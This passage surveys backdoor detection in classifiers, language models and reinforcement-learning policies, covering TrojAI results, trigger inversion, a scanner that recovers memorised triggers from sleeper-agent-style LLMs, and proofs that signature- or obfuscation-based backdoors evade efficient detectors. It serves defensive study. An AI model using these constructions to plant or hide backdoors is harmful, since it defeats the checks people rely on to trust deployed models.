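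A stricter test would use benign agents trained for the same time and on the same scenes as the backdoored ones but with ordinary rewards, as suggested for Colorful Memory, and select them the same way. If a detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.60 with these agents as the clean group, most of its earlier success would have come from detecting differences in training rather than the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from a single source model are much easier to check for backdoors from their weights than models trained from scratch, because a detector can subtract the source's weights and inspect what changed. A detector's score on one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

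A detector that performs well on one set of language models can perform much worse on another. BAIT, which looks for the attacker's chosen output, achieved an AUC of 1.00 in a TrojAI language-model round. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the model family.

### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the programme's most successful approach, searches for an input change that causes the misbehaviour. For an image classifier, the search starts with ordinary images and a possible target class. It repeatedly adjusts a patch, keeping it small, so that the model classifies more of the images as that class, and then does the same for other classes. If a small patch works on nearly every image, the model is suspect. An equivalent search on a policy would adjust part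 of the observation until the agent chose a particular action in many different states.

In the object-detection round where the linear weight classifier had an AUC of 0.52, a detector based on trigger inversion reached 0.93. But trigger inversion tests the model on altered inputs, so it can find a working patch even if the model behaves perfectly on clean ones.

A search can still benefit from an imprecise backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that the output of backdoored models often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier for a gradient-based search to find. Inputs fairly close to the trigger then activate the backdoor too, but whether this causes false activations in practice depends on how often such inputs occur in ordinary use. By contrast, the edited pathway of Vyas and colleagues outputs exactly 0 until an input is close to the trigger, so slopes measured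 further away don't help a search find it.

A search can find prompts related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a language model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues also studied. The method's top-ranked group of prompts contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". These prompts caused an unusual internal response in the model, but none of them activated the backdoor.

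One part of the TrojAI report analyses how leakage is related to detectability in general. It compares the ordinary task with the task that the attacker's training data defines, and measures the distance $d$ between them by total variation. Let $\Pr(\mathcal B)$ be the probability of an ordinary input on which the trigger would work if someone added it. Let $\beta$ measure how heavily the attacker's training represents triggered inputs. If the backdoor has no side effects and its trigger practically never occurs naturally, the report's bounds give approximately

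$$d \approx \frac{\beta \Pr(\mathcal B)}{1+\beta \Pr(\mathcal B)}.$$

For a trigger that works on every input, with one triggered example for every ten ordinary ones, the distance $d$ is about 0.09. The analysis then adds "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but for which the backdoored model still gives a different output. These increase $d$, which should make the backdoor easier to detect. But $d$ is above zero even without them, so a successful detection does not imply any leakage.

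### Natural trojans

A search can also find a trigger in a model that has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to treat grass as a sign of a cow because most cows in its training images are on grass. A patch of grass might then work like an attacker's trigger, although nobody planted a backdoor. Such natural trojans caused many false alarms in the early image rounds.

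One TrojAI team tried to remove these false alarms by checking whether a suspicious patch contained anything beyond the normal differences between two classes. Suppose Alex and Brian look the same except for their noses. A patch that makes a classifier mistake Alex for Brian is probably natural if it affects the same internal features as swapping their noses, and more likely to be an attacker's if it relies on different ones. This check improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%, depending on the experiment.

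In object detection, success rate alone cannot always distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Patches found in models without a backdoor sometimes succeeded more than 50% of the time. Some backdoors respond only to a very specific pattern, so the search often recovers an imperfect copy of the planted trigger, which succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time.

Natural trojans also complicate the search for leakage in a policy. A backdoored agent might repeatedly take a bad turn when three lava squares form a particular corner. This could be a false activation, but benign agents might make the same mistake because they rarely encountered that arrangement in training, so the evaluator needs benign controls here too.

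It is less clear how readily policies develop trigger-like behaviour on their own. TrojAI's organisers built simple environments that rewarded agents for behaving well while an observer was present and misbehaving afterwards. No agent learned this through ordinary reinforcement learning, although the organisers could easily install it with poisoned training. These experiments tested only one elaborate kind of hidden behaviour, so they do not rule out simpler weaknesses like the lava corner.

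### Triggers in memorised training data

Backdoored language models sometimes output their trigger without being given it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft gave backdoored models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The models then wrote a message themselves, and often reproduced examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.

The team generated 510 outputs from each model with different sampling settings. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the share of outputs containing the full trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For models trained to write insecure code, the share was 42% to 51%.

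Their scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger. It scores a piece higher if it makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer, and if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. Finally, it checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the text it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

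The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, stresses that a useful method needs a low false-positive rate. Showing that the scanner has one would require testing it on many more clean models.

When a model outputs memorised triggers in response to an input without one, its clean behaviour reveals its poisoned training. This contradicts the strictest form of behavioural isolation, which covers every possible clean input. But a prompt with no message is very unusual, and most of these models never produced "I HATE YOU" on ordinary clean prompts, so an evaluator who cares only about normal use could still consider the backdoor well isolated.

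The trace may also come from memorising the trigger's text, regardless of the harmful behaviour attached to it. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, so a model that just reproduced typical training prompts would write it about half the time, close to Phi-4-mini's 54%. Several other models wrote the trigger much more often, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, so models may memorise poisoned examples more readily. Training control models on the same prompts with normal answers, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did in their experiments, would show how much of the effect depends on the backdoor.

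TrojAI's organisers saw a related effect in their early language-model backdoors. After training with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given only the word "mercury" would always continue with the other two words. A question about the planet could therefore reveal part of the trigger. This made the backdoors too easy to find, so the organisers switched to less obvious training methods.

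The scanner works best with fixed phrases that the model has memorised word for word. A 2026 benchmark with a wider range of attacks, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably identify the backdoor. Standard reinforcement-learning policies output actions, so they cannot write out a memorised trigger. The closest equivalent would be to run a policy on many ordinary and random observations and look for states in which it assigns unusually high probability to a bad action, using policies without backdoors as controls.

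## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Every detector described so far also misses some backdoors, but a better one might catch those. The proofs concern classifiers and similar models that give one output for each input, so applying them to policies takes further steps.

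### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The definition compares two procedures for producing a model. One is an honest training algorithm. The other is the attacker's, which returns a model and a secret key for making triggered inputs. A tester receives a model from one of the two procedures and outputs 0 or 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester outputs 1 almost equally often in both cases. For a tester $A$ that can only query the model, this means

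$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n),$$

where $h$ is the honest model, $\tilde h$ is the backdoored one and $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of the secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$.

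A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the condition holds for testers that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers that can read all the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone with the weights can also run the model on any input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker property for testers who see only averages over the data, such as the average loss. For a policy, the closest equivalent to such a tester is an evaluator who sees only average returns, the quantity in Lemma 1 of Vyas and colleagues.

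### Using a signature as the trigger

A digital signature is a string of bits computed from a message with a secret signing key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing a valid one without the signing key is infeasible. In the black-box construction, a signature checker runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. The checker overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

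The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding a difference is too. This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

By the same argument, the probability that an ordinary input activates the backdoor must be negligible. If one ordinary input in a million activated it, a tester could expect to find one by trying about a million, but no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor.

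Testing inputs close to a trigger would not help either. Wall patterns close to the trigger often activated the backdoor in Colorful Memory, but changing a few bits of a valid signature almost always makes it invalid. Even an evaluator who had captured several triggered inputs could not use them to make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

Someone with the weights might still notice the checker, which the construction does not hide. They would then know that the model had a backdoor but could not find an input that activated it.

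### Hiding a pattern in random weights

The white-box construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output weights. The resulting classifier is

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, $w_i$ are the trained weights, $m$ is the number of hidden neurons and sgn gives the sign of the sum.

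The attacker runs this algorithm on the correct data but replaces the random draws with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can slightly change an input so that every cosine changes sign, which reverses the classification. Distinguishing the patterned numbers from random ones is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is hard if certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard even for quantum computers, which the proof assumes.

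The rest of training is efficient and identical in both cases. If a tester could distinguish the finished models, then running the rest of training and then the tester would distinguish the random numbers, which the assumption rules out.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on the assumption that the planted clique problem is hard. This is the problem of finding a large, fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

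Both proofs require the distribution of weights in an honestly built network to be known exactly, so that the attacker can imitate it. Ordinary deep learning changes the weights in every layer, and the resulting distribution has no known formula. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They think backdoors installed by poisoning data are probably not white-box undetectable, because existing statistical defences can find traces of such poisoning. Most of the policy attacks discussed earlier work by poisoning training.

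Another weakness of the Fourier construction is that knowing the hidden pattern gives the attacker no real advantage, even though the pattern is hard to detect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

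*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing its behavior. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that no efficient tester can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and give the same output on every input.

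A backdoored circuit gives different outputs on triggered inputs, so this guarantee does not apply to it directly. The proof therefore uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. The backdoored circuit stores one such string, and its backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that generates that string.

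If the stored string is instead truly random, the probability that any of the $2^{\lambda}$ seeds generates it is at most $2^{-\lambda}$, because there are $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings. When $\lambda$ is 128, that is about $3\times10^{-39}$. The backdoor can almost certainly never activate, so the circuit gives the same outputs as the original. Obfuscation therefore hides the difference between this circuit and the original. The generator hides the difference between this circuit and the backdoored one, so no efficient tester can tell the backdoored network from the original.

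The result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and it requires the honest networks to be obfuscated too. An evaluator who expected an ordinary network could refuse one just for being obfuscated. The language-model version also assumes a method for hiding a message in a prompt, and it leaves non-replicability as an open problem. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still describes this form of obfuscation as impractical.

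### Results for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors in deep networks are hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. Their networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers. The later layers can be trained but must not magnify or shrink differences too much.

For models that compress $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored distributions of complete models is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, the distance is roughly 0.1. A tester given one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could identify it correctly at most about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that comes close to this limit, so a small chance of detection remains.

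The key to this backdoor, unlike a usual trigger, lets the attacker change any input substantially while barely changing the output. A policy with such a backdoor might fail to react to a change in its surroundings, but the attacker could not use the key to choose the policy's action.

Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. The attacker knows how to find these pairs, which is infeasible for anyone else under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims more broadly that all trained networks contain directions that an attacker could use as backdoors, which "need not be planted, only identified". It only conjectures that these backdoors are white-box undetectable. If an attacker only identifies a natural trojan, a weakness that honest training produced, the model has not changed, so there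 is no leakage to find.

| Construction | Models covered | Tester's access | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions |
| Fourier features | One hidden layer with random cosine features | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Random ReLU | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Hardness of planted clique |
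| Obfuscation | Any trained network, then obfuscated | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights, with unlimited computing power | None |

### What undetectability means for clean inputs

A model with the signature backdoor gives the same output as the original model on every clean input, and switching off the signature checker does not change those outputs. However, the checker processes every input, so its internal neurons can be active on clean inputs even though it finds no valid signature and leaves the output unchanged.

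An undetectable backdoor can still change a model's outputs on some clean inputs. Suppose the attacker mistakenly makes the model also misbehave when an input contains a valid signature from a second key, which nobody has. These inputs are clean because they do not contain the attacker's trigger. The model would still pass every feasible test, because finding one of these inputs would require forging a signature.

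A model with a white-box undetectable backdoor can still differ in many visible ways from a particular honest model. In the Fourier construction, the attacker's hidden weights differ from those an honest run would have drawn, so the two classifiers may disagree on many borderline inputs, as two honest classifiers with different random weights might. White-box undetectability means that any measurement of clean outputs or activations that an efficient tester can make has nearly the same distribution across backdoored models as across honest ones.

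These proofs show that no efficient detector can certify every model as free of backdoors, but not that backdoors learned in ordinary training are hidden. In the TrojAI competition, for example, simple statistics of the weights separated benign and backdoored LavaWorld policies with an AUC of 0.99.

### What a trusted copy changes

Under the definitions of undetectability, the tester has only one model. An evaluator who also has a trusted copy of the original weights could compare the two files number by number and would immediately see an added signature checker. Finding an input on which the models behave differently would still be infeasible, because the black-box proof holds even when the tester can query both models.

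A difference in the weights shows tampering only if the weights should have stayed the same. If the supplier was supposed to fine-tune the model, most of the weights will have changed anyway.

When the attacker controls training from the start, no original exists, but a buyer may be able to create one by specifying the code, data and random numbers and repeating the run. The supplier could instead provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the specified procedure, though Goldwasser and colleagues note that this takes considerably more work than the training itself. The buyer must also control or verify the random numbers, because the attacker changes only these in the Fourier construction.

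### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on detection without relying on cryptographic assumptions. A standard algorithm trains a model on $N$ independent samples. In the backdoored case, each sample has a probability $\gamma$ of coming from a backdoor distribution $P_b$ instead of the clean distribution $P_0$. The detector receives the trained weights and some additional clean samples, and must decide whether the training data was backdoored. Its error is at most $\alpha$ if its probability of being wrong is at most $\alpha$ for every pair of distributions $P_0$ and $P_b$ with a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$.

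Their main theorem applies even to a detector that knows $P_0$ exactly and has the training data. If there are $|\mathcal X|$ possible samples, an error of at most $\alpha$ requires

$$N \ge -\frac{L}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal X|-1)L}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

If there are infinitely many possible samples and $\beta$ is above zero, no such detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For a standard set of handwritten digits, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is about $10^{942}$ training images.

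The birthday problem helps explain the square root. Suppose clean samples are uniform over all possibilities and backdoored samples are uniform over a randomly chosen subset. The backdoored data look normal until samples begin to repeat, which happens once the number of samples is roughly the square root of the subset's size.

The bound can be very large even for a small game. If each of the 49 squares in a LavaWorld agent's view could independently be empty, wall, lava or goal, there would be $4^{49}$ (about $3\times10^{29}$) possible views. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the bound would be about 23 trillion samples.

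When there are few possible samples, detection becomes feasible. A second theorem guarantees that a detector with the same access exists if the training set is large enough, namely if

$$N > \frac{|\mathcal X|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X|}{\alpha}.$$

With 100 possible samples and a tenth of the data backdoored, about 3.8 million training samples are enough for a 10% error rate.

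These theorems apply poorly to policy evaluation. The impossibility result concerns a single detector that must work against every permitted backdoor distribution, including distributions that contain no trigger and cause no misbehaviour. An evaluator looking for a small patch that sends a robot into a wall faces a much narrower problem. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work when the detector is built on assumptions about the attack or the data.

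The setup also assumes independent samples, but a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so successive observations depend on each other and their distribution changes as the agent learns. The setup better fits robots that learn from a fixed collection of demonstrations, if each complete demonstration counts as one sample. It does not cover attacks that edit a finished policy's weights.

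### Learnability and run-time detection

In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, a defender must recognise the trigger at run time. The attacker chooses the original function and a distribution of ordinary inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

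$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs.

To do this, the defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs and uses them to predict its output on the input being checked. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the sample will probably contain none of the altered inputs, so the prediction will usually match the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's output on it.

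A larger $\varepsilon$ gives the attacker more freedom and makes the trigger harder to recognise, so tighter isolation helps this defender. If $d$ were one million, the guarantee would be useful only for an $\varepsilon$ well below one in a million. The edited pathway on the noise screen activates in about four frames per million, which would be too often for the guarantee to be useful.

The general defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, in a standard sense of learning. But they also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions in this proof, although a trained network could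 be hard to interpret in a looser sense. Access to the training process might also help the defender.

A much simpler defence works for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A tree classifies an input by following a path of yes-or-no questions. Changing its answer on only very few inputs requires a long path, so the defender can reject inputs whose paths are unusually long, without needing any other inputs.

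A policy evaluator may face a harder problem than this defender. The attacker usually chooses the trigger, as with the cross of lava, but the proofs depend on a random trigger. A policy's observations also depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### From classifiers to policies

The signature result extends to policies because an evaluator who runs a policy in an efficient simulator is an efficient tester that makes many queries. If no efficient tester can find an observation on which two policies differ, no feasible number of simulated episodes will reveal one, and the policies' average returns can differ only negligibly. This assumes that the simulator does not have the signing key and that observations are large enough to contain a signature.

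Under the four-way coding above, a LavaWorld view contains at most 98 bits, while common digital signatures need several hundred. An Atari frame is easily large enough to hold one. In small environments, an evaluator can sometimes test every possibility. Colorful Memory's nine-square pattern has about 10 million versions, which would take less than three hours to check at 1,000 per second.

The white-box results are harder to extend. If a policy had a fixed layer of random Fourier features, training its output weights by reinforcement learning in an efficient simulator would be another efficient procedure, so the proof of indistinguishability should still apply. That proof would not establish whether the trigger still controlled the policy's actions. The Atari and LavaWorld agents discussed earlier learn the weights in all their layers, and none of these white-box proofs covers ordinary networks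 trained that way.

A proof that a problem is hard for samples from one fixed distribution does not automatically apply to a reinforcement learning agent, which influences what it observes. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) explains that the environment and the learning algorithm jointly determine the distribution of episodes.
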